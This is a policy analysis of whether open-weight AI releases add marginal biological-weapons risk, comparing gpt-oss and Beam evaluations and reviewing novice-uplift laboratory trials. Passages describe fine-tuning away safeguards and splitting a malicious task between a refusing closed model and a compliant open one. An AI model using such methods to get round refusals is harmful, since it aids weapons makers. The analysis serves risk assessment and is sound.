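Some people defend a release even though they accept that it would make the world more dangerous in one respect. In a 2025 forum post, an AI safety researcher considered what would happen if companies released open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. The researcher estimated, with great uncertainty, that about 100,000 more people would die each year on average than if only well-protected closed models had this ability. Most of those deaths came from a small added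 chance of a severe pandemic. The post puts the death toll of COVID-19 at around 30 million, so an added one-in-300 chance each year of a similar pandemic would produce that average. At $1 million to $10 million per death, the damage would be $100 billion to $1 trillion a year.

The researcher still thought the benefits were probably greater. People outside the AI companies can retrain open-weight models and examine their internal workings, which may help them learn how to keep more powerful AI under human control. Releases also show the public what AI can do. The researcher put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 percent, a risk so large that even a tiny reduction would matter a lot. A year's 100,000 deaths are about 0.00125 percent of eight billion people, so reducing the probability of human extinction by 0.00125 percentage points would save as many lives on average.

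Nobody can measure so small an effect or be sure of its direction. The researcher acknowledged that open weights might also speed up AI development in general, which would probably be harmful. A commenter objected that safety researchers had hardly used the largest open-weight models of the time and worked mostly with much smaller ones. If so, companies could provide most of the research benefit by releasing only small models. Small models become capable of helping with weapons later than large ones, and developers can more cheaply remove biological data from their training.

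The researcher did not recommend campaigning for such releases, and wanted any company that made them to remove virology from the training data and support better screening of DNA orders. The researcher also thought that open weights would probably become harmful on balance once models could greatly accelerate AI research or copy themselves and survive without human help, and that the case against them would grow stronger once models could speed up the design of new biological weapons.

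This argument shifts the question from whether the danger has risen to whether the benefits justify the rise. That may be the more important question, but the argument does not support judging each model against the last one. Its estimate of 100,000 deaths covers all the harm from having such models in circulation, not just the small addition from the latest. The added benefits of openness also shrink with each release. If safety researchers already have Delta, a successor that is 10 percent better may add little to their work. A developer who counted only the successor's added danger but all the benefits of open research would be using different baselines for danger and benefit.

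## Two open releases measured against earlier ones

OpenAI and Reflection AI have each published a detailed comparison between a new open-weight model and models that people could already download. OpenAI's comparison, from August 2025, covered gpt-oss. Reflection's, from November 2026, covered Beam and included gpt-oss among the older models. By then gpt-oss had become part of the baseline, as the objection to a rising baseline predicts.

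SB 53 probably governed neither release, because OpenAI published gpt-oss before the law took effect and Beam very probably falls below the act's computing threshold. Both companies chose their own baselines.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes on August 5, 2025. Developers of open models had usually estimated the risk of misuse from how often a model refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that refusal rates describe only the published version, which an attacker can change. They therefore fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and tested the result. They did not release the fine-tuned versions.

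The gpt-oss study assumed an attacker who could not train a comparable model from scratch but had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. Few attackers have these resources. The study estimated the most that somebody could get out of gpt-oss, not the help an ordinary user would get.

OpenAI tested whether the fine-tuned model reached High, the lower of the two danger levels in the company's Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For this test, OpenAI mainly compared the model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. OpenAI also tested whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do, by comparing the fine-tuned model with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3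 Thinking.

### What gpt-oss scored

Wallace and colleagues presented their scores in charts. An online summary, Papernotes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, transcribes the values. The transcribed values are consistent with nearly everything the researchers wrote about the results, but they are secondhand, so a difference of a point or two means little.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss | Best open rival | o3 | Expert reference |
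|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that scientists gain from experience | 75.7% | 74.6% (Kimi K2) | 76.9% | 80% |
| Finding mistakes in published procedures | 28.2% | 23.8% (DeepSeek R1) | 39.2% | 54% |
| Long written answers about biological threats | 71.5% | 76.8% (Qwen3 Thinking) | 72.0% | about 20% |
| Finding mistakes in unpublished procedures | 25.7% | 18.4% (DeepSeek R1) | 32.2% | 36.4% |

The tests define the expert reference score differently. On the first test, it is the score the experts would get by pooling their answers and taking the most common one. On the last, it is a score that only about the top fifth of the experts reached.

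Fine-tuned gpt-oss led the open models on three of the four tests, though its lead over Kimi K2 on the first was negligible. Wallace and colleagues reported a statistically significant lead over all the open rivals only on the unpublished procedures. The fine-tuned model was well behind o3 on both tests of finding mistakes. On the first test, Wallace and colleagues put it a point ahead of o3, whereas OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) ranks o3 first.

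SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, provided four more tests. On average, fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than a version of DeepSeek R1 that could browse the web.

In cybersecurity, fine-tuned gpt-oss did not beat o3 on any test, although it came within three points on the hardest set of hacking puzzles. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI did not test the open rivals in this area, so these results do not show how gpt-oss compared with the open baseline.

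### The effect of testing rivals without fine-tuning

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for the biology tests but not the three competing open models, and in most of the tests it gave only its own models web browsing. It therefore compared gpt-oss at its most dangerous with competing models in roughly their ordinary state.

This probably exaggerated what gpt-oss added. On the first test in the table, gpt-oss scored 68.0 percent before fine-tuning and 75.7 percent afterwards with browsing, a gain of 7.7 points. With the same gain, Kimi K2 would have scored 82.3 percent and beaten gpt-oss by more than six points. On the unpublished procedures, gpt-oss gained only 2.7 points, and the same gain would have left DeepSeek R1 at 21.1 percent, still behind gpt-oss. The unequal treatment could therefore explain gpt-oss's lead on the first test but probably not on the unpublished procedures. Nobody knows whether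 the rivals would have gained as much, because OpenAI did not have the capacity to fine-tune them all.

An error in this direction is cautious for a decision about releasing gpt-oss, because if the model looks only slightly better than its rivals with this advantage, its true lead is probably even smaller. Wallace and colleagues also compared the rivals more equally with the released version of gpt-oss, without browsing. On most of the tests, at least one rival already scored as well or nearly as well.

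The researchers acknowledged that they had underestimated what the rival models could do in the worst case. However, that is not a conservative error when judging the total danger. No model in the study passed the expert reference of 80 percent, but a Kimi K2 that scored 82.3 percent would have. OpenAI would then have had a stronger argument that gpt-oss added little, because the models already in circulation were more dangerous than its tests showed.

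### How the comparison affected the release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal review body, concluded that fine-tuned gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI also concluded that the release was unlikely to significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. Wallace and colleagues wrote that their results "contributed to our decision to release the model". The comparison with existing open models was therefore one reason for the release, alongside the finding that the model stayed below High, a threshold that did not depend on what other companies had published.

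OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during testing, and OpenAI added them to the comparison. According to the model card, these two models were advanced enough that gpt-oss no longer significantly raised the state of the art. If OpenAI had finished testing before they came out, the same model would have looked like more of an advance.

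OpenAI gave this comparison more weight than in earlier releases because it would have no meaningful way to intervene once the weights were public. But Raman and colleagues argued from the same fact that an open release should not be justified by comparison with the last one.

OpenAI asked outside experts to review its methods. One of them was METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the dangerous capabilities of AI models. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine of them. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

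METR's main remaining concern was the absolute limit. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High capability in biology, but did not share them. Anyone with enough computing power can download gpt-oss and its rivals and repeat much of the marginal comparison, but outsiders can't check whether gpt-oss fell below High without knowing the thresholds. Comparing models with one another therefore has the advantage of being easier to verify, although OpenAI could remove that advantage by publishing its thresholds.

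The line also depended heavily on one kind of test. METR pointed out that o3 had already beaten the expert references on three of four biology evaluations, the exception being the one on finding mistakes in published procedures. A model could therefore outperform experts on most of the tests and still be below High.

OpenAI's study did not cover another way the baseline could rise. METR gave the example of a biology company that extensively retrains gpt-oss for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights. That model could be more dangerous than any OpenAI tested, and the company might never have compared it with anything.

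Wallace and colleagues used a marginal comparison to support a release, but they essentially shared the critics' objection that such a comparison is not enough. They warned that a series of open releases could gradually push capabilities to High or Critical even if no single release was a clear leap. They therefore recommended that developers of open models also consider absolute risk.

### Beam and its twelve rivals

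Reflection published Beam's weights in October 2026 and described the model's safety tests the next month in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). For the biology tests, Reflection compared Beam with 12 other open models. Most of them, including Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, came from Chinese companies. The comparison also included gpt-oss-120b. It did not include the three open models that OpenAI had used as its baseline, but it did include newer models from the same three developers.

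Even this list omitted an important rival, Muse Spark Open. Meta released it the day before Beam's weights came out and called it the most capable American open-weight model so far, as Marshall reported. Reflection tested a different Meta model, Muse Glimmer. A baseline of released models may therefore be out of date when the new model appears.

Reflection used four of SecureBio's tests of biological knowledge. Each model answered every question three times, without web browsing or other tools.

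| Test | Human-expert reference | Beam | Best other open model | Beam's rank among 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pathogens (100 questions) | 31% | 61% | 60.7% (GLM-5.2) | 1st |
| Virology (107 questions) | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) | Tied for 3rd |
| Molecular biology (200 questions) | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 8th |
| Advanced biology (96 questions) | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 8th |

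The first two tests matter most for weapons. The human pathogens test covers laboratory work with pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use in weapons. The virology test covers practical laboratory problems but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The molecular biology test covers routine laboratory knowledge, and the advanced biology test requires written answers to research problems that few specialists could solve.

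Reflection also tested chemistry, using 408 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Beam scored 62.4 percent. The best model, GLM-5.3, scored 78.2 percent, and guessing would score about 25 percent. Reflection gave no human score for comparison. It concluded that Beam's chemical knowledge was at the level of "general, publicly available science". The test cannot establish this by itself, because it excludes information that its writers considered too sensitive to publish, and so cannot show whether Beam knows any of it.

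### Two impressions of one score

Beam scored 61 percent on human pathogens, nearly twice the expert reference. If a company had set its danger threshold at the level of a human expert, this result would be alarming, because anyone can download a model that outscores specialists on questions about pathogens of concern. But the best rival, GLM-5.2, scored 60.7 percent, so a company that compared Beam only with other open models would see almost no change. Each model made 300 attempts, so Beam's lead is one additional correct answer.

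The contrast is even sharper in virology, where Beam scored 30.9 points above the experts but 4.4 points below the best open model. The same answers make Beam look exceptionally capable or slightly behind, depending on the comparison.

Neither impression is quite right. The comparison with experts exaggerates the difference, partly because the scoring can turn a fairly modest difference in knowledge into a doubled score. On the pathogen, virology and molecular biology tests, each question is a list of statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones. If a question has six statements and the chance of judging each correctly is independent of the others, someone who is right about 82 percent of statements will get about 31 percent of such questions right, while someone who is right about 92 percent will get 61 percent.

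The comparisons with human experts are also approximate. On the pathogen test, SecureBio reported that a score of 31 percent was above the median for expert biologists, but the experts answered only questions suited to their own fields, while the models answered all of them. An expert who does badly on a written test can still look at a failed experiment, try something else and ask a colleague.

The comparison with open models has the opposite weakness. Beam can look ordinary in this group only because every model scores so high. All 13 models beat the expert reference on the pathogen test, and the lowest score was 48.3 percent.

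An expert-level threshold would not much help a company choose between these models, since all 13 would cross it. The company could still have used it to see that open models could now do this, when previously none could.

### What "Limited" means

Reflection rated Beam's risk as "Limited" for both biological and chemical weapons under its Open Safety Framework. The rating means that the model does not materially expand threats "relative to comparable open-weight models" or materially shift the balance between attack and defense. Reflection judged Beam's contribution to biological weapons capability immaterial compared with the open-weight baseline, citing the wide availability of similar capabilities as one reason.

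Reflection's Limited rating depends more on comparison with other models than OpenAI's High level does. OpenAI asked both whether gpt-oss gave beginners meaningful help and whether it improved on earlier open models. The second half of Reflection's definition explicitly compares the model with other open models, and the phrase "attributable to the model" in the first half can easily be read as a comparison too. If all 12 rivals could guide a beginner to a working weapon, a thirteenth model that could do the same might still be rated Limited.

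Reflection also noted that real obstacles to making a weapon remain outside the model, and it ran a trial for which a contractor recruited 20 people without scientific training. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, and each had five hours to write a plan for recreating a virus that had once caused a pandemic. An expert graded the plans, and nobody did any laboratory work.

Nine of the ten people using Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten using Kimi K3. Beam users averaged 0.4 and Kimi users averaged 6.6, but one Kimi user scored 56. Without that score, the Kimi average would be about 1.1. Reflection saw slight evidence that Beam was safer but acknowledged that the result was not statistically significant. It concluded that neither model gave beginners material help.

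That conclusion is stronger than the trial can support. Even if a model enabled 15 percent of beginners to write a good plan, a group of ten would have no successes about one time in five. The trial also had no group that worked with only a library and a search engine, so it could show whether Beam helped more than Kimi K3, but not how much either helped compared with having no AI model.

Beam refused 64.6 percent of 398 high-risk biology requests, behind Muse Glimmer at 77.1 percent and slightly ahead of gpt-oss-120b at 61.3 percent. None of the other ten models refused more than 35.9 percent. Beam also answered 97.2 percent of harmless biology questions, so its caution did little to hinder legitimate users. These results apply to the models as released, and anyone who downloads the weights can weaken the refusals.

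OpenAI ran its worst-case study because of that possibility, but Reflection did not report a similar test among its biology and chemistry benchmarks. Reflection treated all 13 models alike, which avoids the imbalance in OpenAI's comparison, but its scores only compare the models before anyone modifies them. They would not show whether Beam gains more from fine-tuning than its rivals.

### How far the baseline moved in fifteen months

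Three of SecureBio's tests can be roughly compared across the two companies' evaluations. The 2025 figures below come from Papernotes. The table omits virology because the transcribed scores look unreliable.

| Test | DeepSeek R1, 2025 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss with browsing, 2025 | Beam, 2026 | Best open model, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pathogens | 44.1% | 53.6% | 61% | 61% (Beam) |
| Molecular biology | 43.0% | 48.8% | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
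| Advanced biology | 26.7% | 47.9% | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |

OpenAI's study began with DeepSeek R1 as its main open baseline. Without browsing, the best open models of 2026 beat R1 by 16 to 21 points. If Reflection had also used R1 as its baseline, Beam would have led by about 17 points on human pathogens and 11 on advanced biology, increases that would have been hard to call immaterial. Against the 2026 models, Beam led by 0.3 points on one test and trailed on the other. Reflection's finding of little marginal risk therefore depends considerably on when it made the comparison.

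The change looks smaller in the middle columns. Beam did no better than fine-tuned gpt-oss on molecular biology, and ten points worse on advanced biology, so a skilled attacker may already have been able to achieve part of the apparent rise since 2025. The scores don't show that Beam is less capable, because OpenAI's fine-tuned version had web browsing and special training, and Beam had neither.

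The tests have also changed. The advanced biology test grew from 70 questions to 96, and Reflection used a July 2026 version of the pathogen test. The two companies also ran the models with different settings. These differences probably can't fully explain a gap as large as 17 points, but the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

Another measurement suggests that open models are improving quickly. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that leading open models were four to five months behind closed ones on a set of narrow hacking tasks, compared with six to ten months in its 2025 tests. The institute did not measure weapons knowledge in this comparison.

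This does not prove that judging models against one another caused the rise. gpt-oss became part of Beam's baseline, but removing it would not have changed the comparison much, because GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 had the best rival score on every biological knowledge test. The Chinese models therefore did much more than OpenAI's release to make Beam look acceptable, and their developers might have released them even without comparing them with other models. Two releases are also too few to establish a trend in how companies decide what to release.

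Higher scores also do not prove that the public is in greater danger. All four of Reflection's biological knowledge tests measure answers to questions, not whether good answers help someone make a weapon. The two evaluations establish only that, between August 2025 and November 2026, the open models a developer could cite as already available became substantially better at answering questions about dangerous biology.

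## Whether a weapons maker could use a released model instead

The marginal-risk argument depends on whether someone whom Arden's closed model refused could do as well with the open-weight Delta. We cannot infer this from a high score on a biology test. If attackers could not or would not switch to Delta, Arden's safeguards would prevent nearly as much harm as they did before Delta's release.

Williams and colleagues set out three conditions under which a company could lower its safeguards against misuse without increasing the total risk. Attackers must know about the less protected model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. The researchers consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. They also assume that the two models are equally capable, which is often untrue when one is open-weight and the other is among the best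 closed models.

### Whether attackers know about the released model

Popular open-weight models are easy to find. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b is downloaded from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. Many of those downloads are probably repeated or automated. The paper also notes that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

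A weapons maker may know that such models exist without knowing which one could help with a weapon. Williams and colleagues point out that information about a model's dangerous capabilities may not be public, and that an attacker might choose a famous model over a more dangerous one. If Arden's chatbot is widely known and Delta is known mainly to programmers, weaker safeguards at Arden would help people who would never have found Delta.

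This protection shrinks as developers publish more. Reflection's report on Beam, for example, shows how 13 open models rank on questions about dangerous pathogens. Someone willing to spend months growing a virus would probably also take an afternoon to compare models. The attackers least likely to know about Delta are therefore the least thorough, and they are probably also the least likely to succeed with any model.

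### The cost of switching

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that an open-weight model can require substantial computing resources and expertise, whereas companies design closed models to be easy to use. A computer running Beam, for example, normally has to hold all 501 billion parameters in memory, even though few of them are active at a time. At one byte each, they take up about 500 gigabytes, far more memory than a home computer has. An attacker would have to rent specialized hardware or settle for a smaller model.

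Using an open-weight model through a website is easier than installing it. Some companies run these models on their own machines and let customers use them cheaply, so a person who cannot install Delta may still be able to use it. But the requests then pass through the host's computers, where the host can monitor or filter them, and an attacker loses much of the privacy that makes open models attractive.

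Williams and colleagues think that switching models is probably easy in most cases, but that moving from a closed model to an open one may be relatively difficult. An attacker who already uses Arden's model may instead keep trying to get around its safeguards.

Even moderate obstacles to switching models can preserve much of a safeguard's effect. In the made-up trial, Arden's safeguards prevented 10 − 9*s* successes per 100 attackers, where *s* is the share who switch to Delta. If 75 percent of the attackers know about Delta and 80 percent of those can get it running, *s* is 0.6. The safeguards then prevent 4.6 successes per 100 attackers, nearly half of the 10 they would prevent if no one switched.

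### Whether an open model's safeguards survive modification

Delta can be a substitute only if it answers the weapons maker's questions. Casper and colleagues conclude that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data. Developers can only hope to make this harder. An attacker may not need to do this themselves, since other people have already modified many models and shared them.

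A developer can do better by filtering dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. An attacker then has to teach the model something new rather than just remove a refusal. Casper and colleagues cite recent studies in which filtering significantly reduced what models knew about topics related to biological weapons. One team's filter used less than 1 percent of the computing power used to train the model, but it also discarded many harmless documents.

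Filtering does not always work. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective, and that filtering seems to last better when developers remove a whole scientific field rather than a niche topic. But removing a whole field makes the model less useful to honest biologists.

If Delta's developer had filtered out virology, Delta would be a poor substitute for Arden's model, and Arden would have a weaker excuse for relaxing its safeguards. But an attacker needs only one capable open model whose developer did not filter, so the protection depends on the least careful developer near the frontier.

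### Using two models together

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed that two models can be more dangerous together than either is alone. They considered an attacker with a capable closed model that refused malicious requests and a weaker open model that usually complied. The attacker split up the work and gave the closed model only parts that looked harmless.

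In one experiment, models had to write working programs with deliberate security flaws. The most complementary pair, one open model and one closed, succeeded 43 percent of the time, while neither exceeded about 3 percent alone. The benefit was much smaller for another open model, which succeeded 25 percent of the time alone and 31 percent with the same closed model.

Those models are now very old, and the experiments concerned code, images and manipulative posts, not weapons. Later evidence from biology is indirect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), beginners could use several AI models at once and check one against another. They improved greatly, but no group had only a single model, so the study cannot show how much using several models together contributed.

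It is still easy to see why a second model might help in a laboratory. If Delta and Arden's model make different mistakes, a person who consults both has a better chance of noticing one. Suppose that beginners who use both succeed 20 times in 100, compared with 15 for Arden's model and 14 for Delta. Without safeguards at Arden, everyone who knows how to use Delta would use both. The safeguards then prevent:

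[20*s* + 15(1 − *s*)] − [14*s* + 5(1 − *s*)] = 10 − 4*s*

Even if every attacker can use Delta, the safeguards could prevent as many as six successes per 100, rather than one. But the attackers in Jones and colleagues' experiments got help from the closed model without getting around its refusals, because each request looked innocent. Some of the six would therefore succeed anyway, unless Arden could recognize a dangerous project from such requests.

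### How far open models trail closed ones

The research organization Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index of capability. On this index, the best open-weight models of early 2026 were on average four months behind the best closed models, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated a gap of three months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists its measurements of narrower abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute has made its own estimate for hacking, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

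| Ability | Date of estimate | How far open models trailed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Overall | May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking | August 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Semafor |
| Assembling furniture, judged from photographs | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

Lambert (2026) objects in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single figure for the gap hides which capabilities the models have. The table supports this, since the lag is longer for both specific abilities than for the overall index.

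Of these tests, the furniture test is the closest to helping someone at a laboratory bench, because the model has to reason about a photograph of a half-built object. Scores on it rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months. At an even pace, that is about 36 points in seven months. When models are improving this quickly, one that is a few months behind can be much less capable.

None of these estimates is for biology, but the scores from August 2025 suggest that the gap there also depends on the task. The fine-tuned gpt-oss nearly matched OpenAI's closed model on practical laboratory knowledge, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes, but was well behind it at finding mistakes in procedures. This is weak evidence, since it covers only one company's pair of models from more than a year ago, but it fits the idea that open models catch up sooner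 in knowledge than in troubleshooting.

The made-up example assumed that Delta was almost as good as Arden's model, and a wider gap would change the result a lot. If Arden's next model enabled 25 successes per 100 and Delta still enabled 14, Arden's safeguards would prevent 20 − 9*s* successes per 100, which is 11 even if every attacker switched to Delta.

If an equally capable open model appears four to seven months after a safeguarded one, the safeguards mostly delay access to that capability. That delay is more useful if suppliers and governments use it to improve defenses, such as checks on DNA orders.

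### What happened when beginners worked in a laboratory

The largest laboratory trial so far compared people who could use AI models with people who had only the internet. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological science. The researchers gave 77 participants, chosen at random, access to the internet and to the latest closed models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

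The participants worked in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Staff trained them in safety but gave them no scientific instruction. They attempted five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. They had to choose their own methods and materials, and could try each task as often as they liked.

Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 percent), who worked without AI. AI seemed to help most with keeping human cells alive and growing. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at this task, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, a statistically significant difference.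 The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. The AI group did get further before failing, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

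The trial is good evidence against a very large average effect from the models of mid-2025, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. The researchers had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the separate tasks into one process.

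A much smaller trial points in the same direction. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a particular protein. Three of the five who had ChatGPT o1 completed the three-day procedure on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in the AI group's favor would still occur about one time in four. Staff also helped participants who got stuck.

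Neither trial tested an open-weight model, so neither measured how well one could replace a closed model. But if open models trail by about four months, the best had roughly caught up with the closed models in Hong and colleagues' trial by the end of 2025. That trial is therefore a reasonable guide to how much a downloaded model could have helped a beginner at that time, and it suggests modest help at most.

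### Why high test scores need not mean practical help

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). In Zhang and colleagues' study, 57 beginners attempted eight sets of biology problems on a computer, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with access to closed models of the same generation as o3 were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores.

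These results differ strikingly from the laboratory results, although the studies measured different things. Several explanations are likely, and each affects whether Delta could replace Arden's model.

The expert who writes a test question does part of the user's work by choosing the correct technical terms and including the facts that matter. A beginner whose cells are dying may not know which facts matter, recognize a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Hong and colleagues suggest this as one reason for their result. Relatedly, Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than beginners using them.

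Laboratory evidence is also messier than the evidence used in tests. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduces a new set of 100 tasks, warns that existing tests may not capture the ambiguity of everyday work because they rely on charts and images selected for scientific papers. Similarly, language models score almost perfectly on medical licensing exams, but Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) caution in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* that this does not necessarily carry over to real settings.

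Some skills are hard to put into words. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching than by reading. In the AI group, 40 percent never uploaded a photograph, so the models had no images showing what was going wrong.

Finally, a long project can fail at any step. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, model an attack as a chain of steps that must all succeed, so the chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. If a project has ten steps and a beginner has an 80 percent chance at each, the whole project succeeds about 11 percent of the time. A model that raises the chance at one step to 95 percent increases the overall chance only to 13 percent, while a model that raises it to 90 percent at every step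 increases the overall chance to 35 percent. A model that helps a little at every step can therefore matter more than one that does very well on a test of a single skill.

Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6 percent of participants had little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information, despite the models' safeguards. The participants' questions came from scientific tests and may have looked less suspicious than an attacker's. Still, some attackers in 2025 might not have needed to switch to an open model, because closed models would have answered their questions.

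### How much of the failure was the models' fault

*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis of Hong and colleagues' trial published in November 2026, suggests that beginners did not fail only because they lacked manual skill. Better models might therefore help them, and the difference between Arden's model and Delta could matter in a laboratory. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans studied participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, concentrating on a task in which they had to choose the correct pieces of DNA on a computer before joining them in the laboratory.

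Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of the 60 completed the task, so hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of them correct, and used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. If only those 29 could have succeeded, the success rate for the hands-on part was as high as 41 percent (12 of 29), not about 20 percent. People who chose correctly may have been more able in general, so the others might not have done as well even with better advice.

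The researchers concluded that the models of mid-2025 often gave wrong advice and handled badly written questions much worse than models from 2026, which no longer make several of the important mistakes. A new trial could therefore find a larger effect. If open models lag by four to seven months, they may by now have made much of the same progress, but this is inferred from general tests rather than measured in biology.

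### Troubleshooting compared with published text

Unlike a published procedure, a model can help a person troubleshoot a failed experiment. It can generate questions about what the person did, analyze a photograph and suggest something else to try.

But a model can also introduce errors that a book would not contain. While designing their trial, the Los Alamos researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that worked with video and audio as well as text, and its instructions often included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but the models frequently gave them wrong DNA sequences and materials. Over the eight weeks, participants with the models came to think them less helpful, while those without became more convinced that the models would have helped.

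Deciding what a laboratory should do next remains hard even for recent models. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents the records of 20 real experiments in drug discovery and genomics, asked what to do next, and checked each answer against 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8 percent of the criteria, and the weakest, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, met 18.4 percent. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge, but they rarely used it to choose the right next step.

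With only 20 tasks and one attempt at each, the scores are imprecise, and a laboratory's actual decision is not always the best one. But the gap between the best and weakest agents is too large to be due to chance. Two models can know much the same biology but differ considerably in how well they troubleshoot. Delta's scores on written questions would therefore not establish that it could replace Arden's model for someone whose experiment keeps failing.

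### Who could switch, and for which tasks

A weapons maker could most plausibly replace a closed model with an open one for finding and explaining what is already known. Open models score close to closed ones on such questions, and the user needs only a few good answers, not weeks of support. Someone who can use a website that hosts Delta would lose little if Arden's model refused.

Trained biologists who want to carry out an established procedure could also plausibly use a released model instead. They know how to ask a precise question, can recognize a bad answer and already have the manual skills. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that experts in neighboring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, and an open model could probably fill many of them. Well-funded groups have a further advantage because they can run the largest open models privately and connect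 them to other software. The same review notes that tools for planning and acting can make a model more capable.

These attackers are probably the most likely to succeed, and Arden's safeguards may do the least to stop them. But there is little evidence about them, since both laboratory trials studied beginners. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

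A closed model probably still adds something for beginners who need help over several weeks. They ask vague questions, send unclear photographs and cannot tell when the advice is wrong, so they depend on the model to make up for their mistakes. Recent models have improved at this, and even a few months' progress could matter. Beginners are also the least likely to know about Delta or be able to run it. Few of them would succeed with either model, but Arden's safeguards would prevent a larger share of those successes.

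A specialist trying to make something new might also gain more from the best closed model than from an open one. No publication contains the answer, so success depends on reasoning and on choosing good experiments. It may be several months before an open model is equally capable. No one knows how large this advantage is in biology.

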